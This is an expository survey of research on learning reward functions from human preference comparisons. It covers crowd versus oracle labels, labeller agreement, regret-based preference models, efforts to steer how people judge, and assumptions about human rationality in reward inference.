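A labeller can contradict a game's score by mistake or because they want something other than a high score from the agent. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these two causes. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player in nine games, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The human labellers were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Compared with labels generated from the game's score, their labels produced a better agent in one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse agents in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The two kinds of labels gave similar results in most of the other games.

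Ibarz and colleagues estimated that the contractors made labelling mistakes 5 to 10 percent of the time. To measure the effect of such error rates, they added random mistakes to the oracle's answers. The mistakes did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, so they explain part of the poor result in that game.

The contractors also judged clips by criteria other than the score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and collect an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the score, and the agent became passive. If the estimate of 5 to 10 percent counts every disagreement with the score, it includes some of these deliberate choices.

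The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. Rewarding progress had helped in Enduro, but here it trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. This may be because a driver who keeps gaining on the next car eventually passes it, while a character in a maze can keep repeating a promising movement without getting anywhere.

### Fifty people for every pair

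In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison. They taught a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, using labels from either humans or an oracle.

The agent first practised for 10,000 steps without any feedback. Ten rounds of questions followed, one every 20,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 190,000. In each round, the program chose 200 pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, and 50 people judged each pair. They read a description of the task and chose the better clip, called the two equal or answered that they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, but if most people couldn't tell, the pair was discarded. The reward model received 100 labelled pairs per round, or 1,000 in total, and the agent continued training until step 500,000. In all,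 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

The table shows normalized returns, averaged over ten runs and over the part of training named in each column.

| Task | Labels | Up to the last round | After the last round | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Human | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Stand | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Walk | Human | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Walk | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
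| Run | Human | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Run | Oracle | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Human and oracle labels worked equally well up to the last round, after which the policies trained on human labels fell behind in all three tasks. They fell short of the oracle's result by 36 percent in standing and by about 12 percent in both walking and running. In running, the oracle's result of 0.60 was itself far below that of the true reward, so people's judgements account for only a small part of the loss.

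### The crowd's early advantage

In the first round, the crowd and the oracle judged identical clips because the agent hadn't yet learned anything about the task. In later rounds the clips differed because each agent had learned from a different set of labels. Metcalf and colleagues therefore used the first round for a more controlled comparison. People judged the same 200 pairs three times, once for each task, and the oracle labelled them too. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a policy for 20,000 steps.

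They also tested whether it helps to choose pairs on which people agree. In the table below, the "human" column shows the results for 100 randomly chosen pairs, and the last two columns show the results for the 100 pairs with the most agreement and the 100 with the least. The second column shows the share of pairs on which the crowd's label matched the oracle's.

| Task | Matching labels | Oracle | Human | Most agreement | Least agreement |
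|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 58% | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Human labels led to better policies than the oracle's labels did in all three tasks. The score of 1.01 for running means that the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward for the same short time, not that the robot could already run.

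Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's advantage to ties. The oracle labels two clips equal only if their returns are exactly the same, which never happened in this round, so it always picked a winner, even between two clips of a robot flailing on the ground. The crowd sometimes labelled such clips equal. *B-Pref*'s simulated expert that declares ties also beat the oracle on one task, probably for the same reason.

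The matching rates also understate how often people agreed with the reward about which clip was better, because every tie counts as a mismatch. Some of the 42 percent of mismatched labels for running are therefore ties rather than wrong answers. This may be one reason the policies for running were nearly equal even though the running labels matched the reward least often.

### Agreement between labellers

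Metcalf and colleagues measured how much people agreed with one another using Fleiss' κ, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

P is the probability that two randomly chosen people who judged a pair gave the same answer, averaged over all pairs. P₀ is the probability that they would agree if everyone answered at random, choosing each answer as often as it was given overall. A κ of 1 means everyone agreed on every pair, and a κ of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would predict.

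κ rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people had only two possible answers and used both equally often, P₀ would be 0.5. In that case, if 34 of 50 people chose one clip and 16 the other, P would be 0.56 and κ would be 0.11. If the votes split 42 to 8, P would be 0.73 and κ would be 0.45. The real labellers had four possible answers, so these splits are only a rough guide.

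Agreement between labellers rose during training, but the policies fell behind at the end, when agreement was highest. Labellers can agree with each other and still give preferences that don't match the reward, because they may all make the same mistake or share a standard that differs from the reward.

Choosing pairs by agreement didn't reliably help either. For standing and walking, the 100 pairs with the most agreement led to worse policies than randomly chosen pairs. For running, they did slightly better, but the difference was within one standard deviation. The pairs with the least agreement did worst in every task.

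A likely explanation is that a reward model learns what is clearly better from pairs with high agreement and which differences hardly matter from pairs with low agreement, so it needs both. This fits the explanation based on ties, because without the close pairs the human labels lost their advantage over the oracle's in standing and walking.

However, the test is weak. People could judge only 173 of the 200 pairs, so the two sets of 100 shared 27 pairs. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, with a κ of around 0.5, so people disagreed quite a lot on most of the pairs in the "most agreement" set. Metcalf and colleagues ran the test only after the first round, so it doesn't show whether selection would help later, when more pairs have a clear winner.

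The majority label also discards the margin of the vote, so a 26 to 24 split gives the reward model the same label as a unanimous vote. Using the share of votes as the label would preserve the difference between weak and strong preferences, and the loss function already allows labels between 0 and 1.

### Why the policies fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide a policy as its behaviour gets closer to the target. The clips then show decent walks that differ in small ways, though an oracle can still rank them exactly. In support of this, human and oracle labels for walking agreed less often in the last two rounds, at about the time the policies began to diverge.

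Other findings fit less well with the idea that the comparisons became harder. Harder comparisons should have reduced agreement between people, but agreement rose. The researchers note that the task may have become easier because pairs more often contained one clearly better clip. For standing and running, the match with the oracle also rose slightly towards the end.

The end of feedback may matter as well. After step 190,000, nobody corrected the reward model, and the agent trained on a fixed reward for another 310,000 steps. If the reward learned from human labels had more flaws, the agent had time to exploit them. This is consistent with the researchers' view that the learned reward didn't generalize well to behaviour close to the target. The experiment can't distinguish poorer labels in late rounds from earlier flaws that did harm only once feedback stopped. Continuing to query the labellers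 until step 500,000 would help separate these explanations.

In the standing task, people may have used a different standard from the benchmark's. Over the course of training, the crowd matched the oracle least on this task, but by the eighth round agreement among people was high on most pairs. Individual carelessness would have made people disagree with one another too. A shared idea of what good standing looks like would explain both observations, as well as the large shortfall on the benchmark's reward. This evidence is indirect, because Metcalf and colleagues didn't ask people for their reasons.

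The benchmark doesn't describe the tasks perfectly either. In one example of the walking policy trained by people, both feet leave the ground, so the robot is running. In the example of running, it is hard to tell whether both feet ever leave the ground. The oracle labels by the same reward that scores the policies, so it has an advantage whenever people mean something slightly different from the benchmark by "walk" or "stand".

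### A crowd is not one expert

A majority vote among 50 people removes most of the mistakes they make independently. If each person had a 30 percent chance of choosing the worse clip in a pair, the vote would be wrong or tied on fewer than three pairs in a thousand. If the chance were 45 percent, as it might be for two very similar clips, the vote would still be wrong about 20 percent of the time. Voting therefore removes almost all careless mistakes on obvious pairs, where errors do the most harm, but it does not remove any bias that most people share.

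A single labeller would be much noisier than the majority vote. In the illustration, a randomly chosen person contradicts the majority 32 percent of the time when the votes split 34 to 16, and 16 percent of the time when they split 42 to 8. The results of Metcalf and colleagues may therefore be better than one crowd member's labels could produce. They also come from one simulated robot and one learning method, which built on PEBBLE and also trained the reward model to predict the robot's movements. Another method might learn more or less from the same labels.

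*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes reward models trained separately for each labeller. Six or seven people had rated clips of two simulated robots, and the researchers converted each person's ratings into comparisons to train that person's model. In Reacher, where an arm reaches for a target, the average return was −31 with these models, compared with −3 with the true reward. For the one-legged Hopper, it was 991, compared with 2,540. A loss function that limits the effect of strongly contradicted labels raised the models' averages to −23 in Reacher and 1,011 in Hopper.

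The shortfalls were large even though each person's ratings produced an average of 9,900 comparisons for Reacher and 5,700 for Hopper. But these comparisons aren't independent. If the researchers paired every clip with every other, 9,900 comparisons come from only about 140 ratings, and one careless rating affects about 140 of them. The study also has no oracle's labels for the same clips, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from people's judgements. Tien and colleagues found that even an oracle's labels could lead to very poor policies in a reaching task.

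Human labels can also work well in fixed datasets. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao et al., 2024) collected labels from crowd workers for 30 tasks, including walking robots, robot hands and driving, and filtered them twice to remove noisy ones. Policies trained on the remaining labels could compete with policies trained on carefully designed rewards. This result doesn't show how good the labels were before filtering.

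### When more than half of the labels contradict the reward

People's preferences conflict most with a benchmark's reward in the two pen-handling datasets that *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* analyses, where the conflict rates are 60 percent (pen-human) and 55 percent (pen-cloned). Both datasets belong to Adroit, a set of simulated hand tasks.

According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, each dataset contains only 100 pairs, labelled by domain experts who followed specific criteria. Someone guessing at random would have about a 3 percent chance of contradicting the reward on at least 60 of 100 pairs, and about an 18 percent chance of contradicting it on at least 55. The contradiction rates above 50 percent could therefore be due to chance, especially in the second dataset. But even a 50 percent rate would be remarkable for experts, because it would mean that their choices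 were unrelated to the reward.

The researchers who reported these rates tested the effect of such noise on a four-legged robot task. They took comparisons labelled by a program that knew the reward and flipped a growing share of the labels. The performance of their method declined only gradually until 20 percent of the labels were flipped. As the share approached 50 percent, performance dropped for both methods they tested, and theirs lost much of its lead. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main limit on performance in the pen tasks.

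The scores on the pen tasks make this conclusion doubtful. The next table combines them with results from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which introduced DPPO. DPPO trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward. FB-PbRL is the method from the 2026 study, and LiRE is an earlier method that fits a reward to ranked lists. CQL and IQL are standard methods for learning from recorded behaviour, and here they used the true reward. Each score is an average of five runs.

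| Method | Learns from | Pen-human | Pen-cloned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | True reward | 44 | 42 |
| IQL | True reward | 54 | 51 |
| DPPO | Human comparisons | 76 | 75 |
| FB-PbRL | Human comparisons | 70 | 89 |
| LiRE | Human comparisons | 5 | 14 |

Two methods trained on human comparisons scored higher on the benchmark's reward than methods with access to that reward. If 60 percent of the labels were wrong uniformly at random, a learner that treated them as correct would tend to learn the opposite of the reward. On the four-legged robot, flipping about half of the labels severely reduced performance. The pen labels therefore don't seem to behave like randomly flipped labels, or the scores depend on something other than the labels.

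The experts may have used a different standard that still leads to good handling of the pen. For example, an expert might prefer a controlled movement that hasn't yet reached the target to a lucky one that earns more reward within the clip. A policy that learned to make controlled movements could earn a high reward over a full attempt. In that case, the conflict rate would be a poor measure of the quality of the labels.

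The labels may also have little effect. Methods that learn from recordings usually stay close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is good, a policy can do well even with a wrong reward. Researchers call this the survival instinct. D4RL, the collection that includes the pen datasets, has this problem, so the 2026 study ran most of its experiments on other tasks. The methods with access to the true reward may also be weak on this task. The DPPO paper suggests that they may struggle because the hand has 24 controls, compared with three to nine in the other tasks. IQL's results varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of about 37, that its averages are unreliable.

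LiRE's low scores show that a policy can fail with these recordings, but the 2026 study attributes them to LiRE's need for repeated segments, so they are weak evidence about the labels. A simple test would be to shuffle the human labels and train again. If performance stayed the same, the policies hadn't learned from the labels, and if it fell, the labels contained useful information that the benchmark's reward doesn't measure.

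A high rate of conflict between human labels and a hand-written reward is weak evidence of human error on its own. Five students taught a robot to do backflips with RIME even though nearly 40 percent of their answers contradicted such a reward, so it is unclear whether those answers were errors. Yuan and colleagues note that earlier work also found frequent disagreement between expert and synthetic labels, and they take this as a sign that the synthetic labels may be misleading. People might, for instance, judge by regret instead of adding up rewards.

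### Specialists and lay people

None of these studies gave the same trajectories to specialists and lay people and then trained policies on each set of labels, so they can't show whether pilots, clinicians, drivers or robot operators give more useful comparisons than other people, or by how much.

Some studies involve expertise without having experts compare trajectories. In the aircraft study by Bewley and colleagues, aerospace engineers helped choose the reward model's inputs, but a program compared the flights. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* learned driving styles in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, but no driver compared the recordings. The researchers ranked them by lap time for fast driving, and by measures such as collisions for aggressive and timid driving.

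In the same study, one of the researchers served as the "domain expert" for a simulated lunar lander and compared 148 pairs of clips, preferring landings on the target pad. Policies trained on rewards fitted to these labels landed on the pad 50 percent of the time with the usual loss function and 70 percent with the new one, compared with 100 percent for policies trained on the simulator's own reward. No lay person labelled the same clips. Christiano and colleagues used both a researcher and contractors, but on different robots, so any difference between the two groups' results could be due to the task.

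Specialist knowledge probably matters more in some tasks than in others. Most people can see that a walker has fallen over, but judging whether a pilot's approach to a runway is safe may require knowing what the aircraft will do after the clip ends. Specialists could also introduce their own bias, such as a preference for the technique they were taught.

A fair test would need a measure of success that favours neither group. If engineers wrote the benchmark's reward, other engineers might match it better simply because they share the same standards. An outcome that both groups accept, such as whether the aircraft lands undamaged, would avoid this problem.

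### Would the same person give the same answer twice?

These studies also don't report how often one person gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. Metcalf and colleagues couldn't measure this, because their platform prevented anyone from judging a pair more than once. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores partly because they found people's comparisons more consistent, but they give no figures. Fleiss' κ doesn't measure this consistency either, because two people can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with each other on every pair.

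Repeated pairs would help to separate mistakes from a different standard. Suppose that a person errs with probability e each time they see a pair, independently of their earlier answer. Their two answers then differ with probability

2e·(1 − e)

A labeller with a 10 percent error rate gives different answers on 18 percent of repeated pairs, and one with a 30 percent error rate does so on 42 percent. Researchers can measure this inconsistency without knowing the true reward. If the pen experts had contradicted the benchmark's reward because they were guessing, about half of their answers would change on a second viewing, but almost none would if they had carefully applied a different standard.

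The formula assumes that every pair is equally difficult. If a person guesses on 20 percent of the pairs and never errs on the rest, their error rate is 10 percent, but only 10 percent of their answers change when they see the pairs again. The formula would give an error rate of about 5 percent. People may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Showing the pair again after a long interval, with the clips' positions swapped, would reduce this effect and reveal a habit of choosing the clip on the left.

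Such a check would take little time. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour in their calculations, and at that rate a person can judge 100 pairs a second time in eight minutes.

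## Studies of what people judge when they compare trajectories

Even an expert who makes no mistakes can mislead a reward learner if the learner assumes the wrong basis for the expert's judgments. The usual form of the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within it. But an expert may also care about where the segment leads. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two driving segments. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the segment ends just before the crash. In the second, a car scrapes the wall and escapes. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet. The paper proposes that people instead judge by regret, which measures how far a segment departs from optimal behaviour, and would tend to prefer the second.

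Regret measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V(s) be the highest return that any policy can earn from state s onwards. If every action has a predictable result, then

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

The term in brackets is the highest total reward the agent can still achieve, given what it did in the segment. A segment has zero regret if every move in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the difference in returns with the difference in regrets, so that the segment with less regret is more likely to be preferred.

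### A van and a coin

A van stands in a row of squares, five moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the destination adds 50, so the best return from the start is 45. The square behind the van holds a coin, which adds 1 each time the van enters that square. Two clips show three moves each. In clip A, the van drives straight towards the destination. In clip B, it reverses onto the coin, drives forward to the start and reverses onto the coin again.

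| Clip | Partial return | Best return from the last square | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 48 | 45 − 45 = 0 |
| B | −1 | 44 | 45 − 43 = 2 |

B's partial return is 2 higher than A's, but its regret is also 2 higher. At β = 1, the partial return model predicts that the expert will choose B with probability 0.88, while the regret model gives the same probability for A.

Now suppose the expert follows the regret model, but the learner assumes partial return and must estimate the reward for a coin. Both clips contain three moves, and B also contains two coins, so the learner can fit a gap of 2 in favour of A only by assigning each coin a reward of −1. Given two equally short routes, a policy trained on this reward would avoid the one with a coin. Although the expert's standard was sensible, more answers would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong value.

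A more flexible reward model, with a separate value for each move from each square, could reproduce all of this expert's answers. It would give good moves a reward of 0 and wasted moves a reward of −1, and the best policy would still be to drive straight to the destination. However, comparisons of equally long clips can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. If the fitted reward were 0.6 too high at every step, reversing onto the coin and returning would earn 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 each time, and the van could earn more by doing this forever than by finishing.

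### What each standard reveals about the reward

Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based answers contain enough information to find the best policies. The proof assumes unlimited answers about every pair of segments and a learner that knows the expert judges by regret. There is no such guarantee for answers based on partial return, even if the learner knows the expert judges that way. One reason is the unknown offset, which matters in any task that can end early. Another is that one-step segments contain no information about how much the expert discounts later rewards.

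A third problem is that when the expert judges by partial return without error, the answers may not show which action is better. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better, because it earns 0.5 on average. If it won 9 instead of 11, it would lose 0.5 on average and the safe action would be better. The expert gives the same answers in both cases, ranking winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing. If the expert sometimes erred as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the frequency of errors would show how large the win is.

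When chance affects results, regret compares the average return of the chosen action with that of the best one, so luck doesn't affect the judgment. An expert who judges by regret would prefer the safe action when the prize is 9 and the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where the risky action loses. These proofs show which standard would be more useful to a learner, but not which one people use.

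### Human choices in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues asked workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips from a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each move costs 1 or 2, depending on the road surface, and some squares hold a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that costs 1. The workers learned these values as amounts of money, played practice rounds, and then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

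The regret model predicted these choices better. Its average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the recorded answer got a probability of about 57 percent from regret, about 54 percent from partial return and 50 percent from guessing (as geometric averages). Neither model therefore predicted the choices well, although part of the loss is unavoidable because every answer of "same" adds at least 0.69. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

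Knox and colleagues then tested which standard leads to better policies. They generated 100 random versions of the game and simulated experts who judged by one standard or the other. Each learner correctly assumed the standard its expert used. A policy counted as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. The regret-based learner found a near-optimal policy more often at every dataset size, whether or not the answers contained random errors. Regret-based answers can therefore be more useful even when the learner interprets both kinds correctly.

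When the learners were trained on the human answers, the choice of standard mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret-based learner found a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both learners always found one, though the regret-based learner's policy nearly always had the higher return.

The dataset favoured partial return, however, because the researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help that learner. Without those comparisons, the learner did worse than a random policy. The researchers had also designed the game so that people could easily spot bad moves but not the best ones, which made the test harder for the regret model. Still, the participants knew the exact rewards and had only a small grid to think about. Most people don't know how well a simulated robot could walk, so they may find it harder to judge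 one by regret.

### Teaching people the learner's standard

If people and the learner use different standards, researchers can change the learner's assumption or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, took the second approach (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered towards a particular standard, and used three interventions:

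- Displaying each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This requires a known reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all.
- Training people to calculate partial return or regret and to choose by it. In one version, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game, about a spaceship.
- Rewording the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" To promote partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and to promote regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

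They also tried the reworded questions in a version of the game with tunnels that move the van to a random exit. There they added a third standard, the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus V(end) minus V(start). If nothing in the game is random, this equals regret with the sign reversed. In the tunnel version, a lucky exit raises the change in expected return, whereas regret depends only on the decision to enter the tunnel. The question for this standard was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

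In the table, a better learned reward is one that led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's answers did.

| Intervention | Target standard | People (target group / control) | Choices | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed values | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Closer to target (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Displayed values | Regret | 43 / 42 | Closer to target (p < 0.01) | Better |
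| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Closer to target (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Closer to target (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training in another game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Closer to target (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training in another game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Better |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Closer to target (p < 0.05) | Better |
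| Reworded question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly closer, not significant | Better |
| Reworded question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly closer, not significant | Better |
| Reworded question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | No consistent change | Mixed |

Training people to use partial return strongly shifted their choices towards it but made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weaknesses of partial return that Knox and colleagues had proved. Getting people's choices to match the learner's assumption therefore helps only if those choices contain the information needed to learn the reward.

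In the spaceship game, training people to judge by regret had no clear effect on their choices, perhaps because the training tired them. They reported more trouble concentrating than people trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already judged largely by regret. The regret model fitted the control group's answers better than the partial return model fitted the answers of people trained in partial return. This supports the earlier finding that people lean towards regret without instruction.

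The evidence for the training and the reworded questions is weaker than the p-values suggest. In each training group, ten people supplied 500 comparisons, and the significance tests treat these as independent even though one person's answers are related. For the learned rewards, the researchers compared performance curves by eye. They also excluded many people who had misunderstood the game or paid too little attention. In the first training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the game, so part of the training's benefit could come from better understanding rather than a change in the standard people used to judge trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that the interventions only teach people more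 about the reward, and concluded that their full results rule it out.

### Clearer answers or different ones

Directing people to use a particular standard may change what preferences they express, as well as how clearly they express them. If a researcher asks which walker has the better immediate outcome, an expert may ignore a fall that is clearly about to happen, even though they care about it. The learner would then receive consistent answers that leave out part of what the expert wants.

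Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change the reward a person has in mind, only how the person turns it into a preference. Their experiments partly support this. All participants learned the same reward before comparing clips, and the researchers scored all the policies by that reward. If an intervention had given people a different goal, the policies should have got worse, but most improved.

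This reply is weaker when nobody has written down the reward, which is the usual reason for asking people to compare trajectories. Researchers then have no independent score for checking whether a new question has left something out. The plain question isn't neutral either, because it leaves each person to choose a standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a machine, and they suggest treating preferences as survey answers rather than observations of something stable. The effect of wording is also hard to predict. In their tunnel experiment, the question meant to promote the change in expected return significantly shifted answers towards regret instead (p < 0.05).

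They also suggest asking people to judge by more than one standard and telling the learner which standard each answer uses. The learner would know more with both kinds of answer than with either alone, because judgements of outcomes can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and judgements of decisions can show that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

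Regret is calculated as if the agent will behave perfectly after the clip ends, but an expert may expect it to make mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one further inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but not if it sometimes swerves. If an expert prefers the cliff road because they overestimate the car's ability, a policy trained on that preference may drive off the edge.

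In one model, the expert judges each action by how an imagined agent would perform, rather than by the best possible behaviour. The expert's ideal belief about this agent is the one that leads them to give the answers that train the best policy. If the agent being trained can learn any policy and receives unlimited error-free answers, the expert should assume it will behave perfectly. If it has a weakness that training can't remove, the expert should allow for that weakness.

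Dandekar and colleagues derive a limit on the harm from a wrong belief. Suppose that in one state the expert misjudges the eventual return of an action by δ. Then

loss in the trained policy's return ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the loss can be up to 100 times the misjudgement, because the agent may return to the same state again and again. The proof assumes one-step clips, error-free answers, and a policy that makes a separate choice in each state and follows every preference.

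The experiment tested the idea with simulated experts on a 7 × 7 grid with a reward of 200 at the goal and a penalty of 200 at each of two cliff squares. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the expert's assumption about how often this happened could be wrong. The table shows the trained policy's average return.

| Rate the expert assumed | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
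|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, but when the agent actually made 10 percent random moves, it was better to assume a perfect agent. Assuming that a perfect agent made 50 percent random moves lowered the return by 4.45, while assuming that an agent with 50 percent random moves was perfect lowered it by only 1.09. An expert unsure of the agent's ability would therefore lose less in this grid by assuming that the agent is good, though another layout could reverse this.

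A separate human study tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. All then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both legally. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 per group. They used only answers given with extreme confidence.

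People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash gives the more cautious answers about 66 percent of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The videos changed how people rated the car's skills, which supports the explanation based on beliefs. But seeing a crash may also remind people that they value safety, which would change their standard rather than their view of the car. Dandekar and colleagues didn't train policies on these answers, so the study can't show whether the effect would change how the car drives. They recommend telling experts about an agent's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of questions.

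### Simulated people with known biases

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell, Dandekar and their colleagues all studied comparisons, but in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan used only demonstrations by simulated people. They found that wrongly assuming that people are noisily rational does more harm than the biases themselves, and that a bias can help the learner if the learner accounts for it.

They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random error, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness, in 20 small random environments. The learner knew the kind of irrationality and its strength, and had to infer which of 64 possible rewards the person was pursuing. After 30 observed actions, every kind except loss aversion led to better inference than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength.

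Biased behaviour can be more informative because it varies more with the reward. In a driving task with four possible rewards, a simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward. The learner inferred almost nothing from watching this driver, with a loss of 1.383 compared with 1.386 for a blind guess among the four rewards. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching this driver reduced the loss to 0.690, about the same as narrowing the four rewards down to two. Similarly, the learner could not infer the size of the prize in the gamble from error-free answers, because the expert would have answered identically in both cases.

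When the learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inference could be worse than if it had kept its initial guess and ignored the demonstrations. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, as did a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness. This suggests that when an expert judges mainly by the end of a clip, like the one in *B-Pref*, a learner could benefit from giving later steps more weight even if it doesn't know the exact weights. Their experiments didn't test this because they included no comparisons.

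*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) shows that a learner can infer the opposite of the true reward from a demonstration if it is wrong about which options the person considered. This kind of error matters much less for comparisons, where the options are the two clips.

### How much to trust each answer

A learner that assumes noisy rationality also has to assume a value for β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) examines how a wrong value affects learning from comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, in which a person chooses when to halt a robot. In simulated grid worlds, the learner first estimated β from 20 answers about known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more answers. When the simulated person was very noisy, estimating β worked much better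 than assuming β = 1, and about as well as knowing the true value.

Assuming too high a value of β did more harm than assuming too low a value. Suppose an expert wrongly picks the worse of two clips whose returns differ by 2, and the learner is comparing two possible rewards, the true one and one that reverses the gap. The wrong answer favours the reversed reward by a factor of e^(2β), which is 2.7 if the learner assumes β = 0.5 but 403 if it assumes β = 3, so a single mistake can outweigh many correct answers. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the expert never errs, no reward explains the answers better than the true one, whatever β the learner assumes. Too low a value then only makes the learner less confident than it could be.

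These results depend on a fixed scale for the possible rewards. A neural network that learns from comparisons alone can compensate for a wrong β by scaling all its rewards up or down. It can't compensate fully if the size of its rewards is limited, or if it combines several kinds of feedback that differ in reliability. The value of β also affects which feedback is worth collecting. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low and less informative when β was high.

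They also found, in simulations and with real people, that estimating β improved reward learning even when mistakes were systematic. Chan and colleagues' seemingly conflicting finding, that a noisily rational model can be worse than no inference at all, came from a test in which they set β to 10 instead of estimating it. Some of the harm they measured may therefore have come from trusting the demonstrations too much rather than from using the wrong kind of model. Repeating their test with an estimated β would show how much of the harm did.

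A drawback of estimating β from known rewards is that the experts have to judge by a goal someone else has given them. They may be more careful with their own goals, or less sure of them. Ghosal and colleagues chose this method for its simplicity and note that a learner could instead estimate β from answers about an unknown reward, by averaging over the possible rewards.

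## Experiments with several experts who disagree

When several experts compare trajectories, the usual approach pools their answers as if one person had given them all. Suppose four experts judge the same two clips many times, and clip A's true return is 2 higher than clip B's. Three of them judge by the true reward with β = 1, so they prefer A with probability 0.88. The fourth does the opposite, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and prefers A with probability 0.12. The pooled probability is (3 × 0.88 + 0.12) / 4, or 0.69, so the learner infers a gap of about 0.80 instead of 2.

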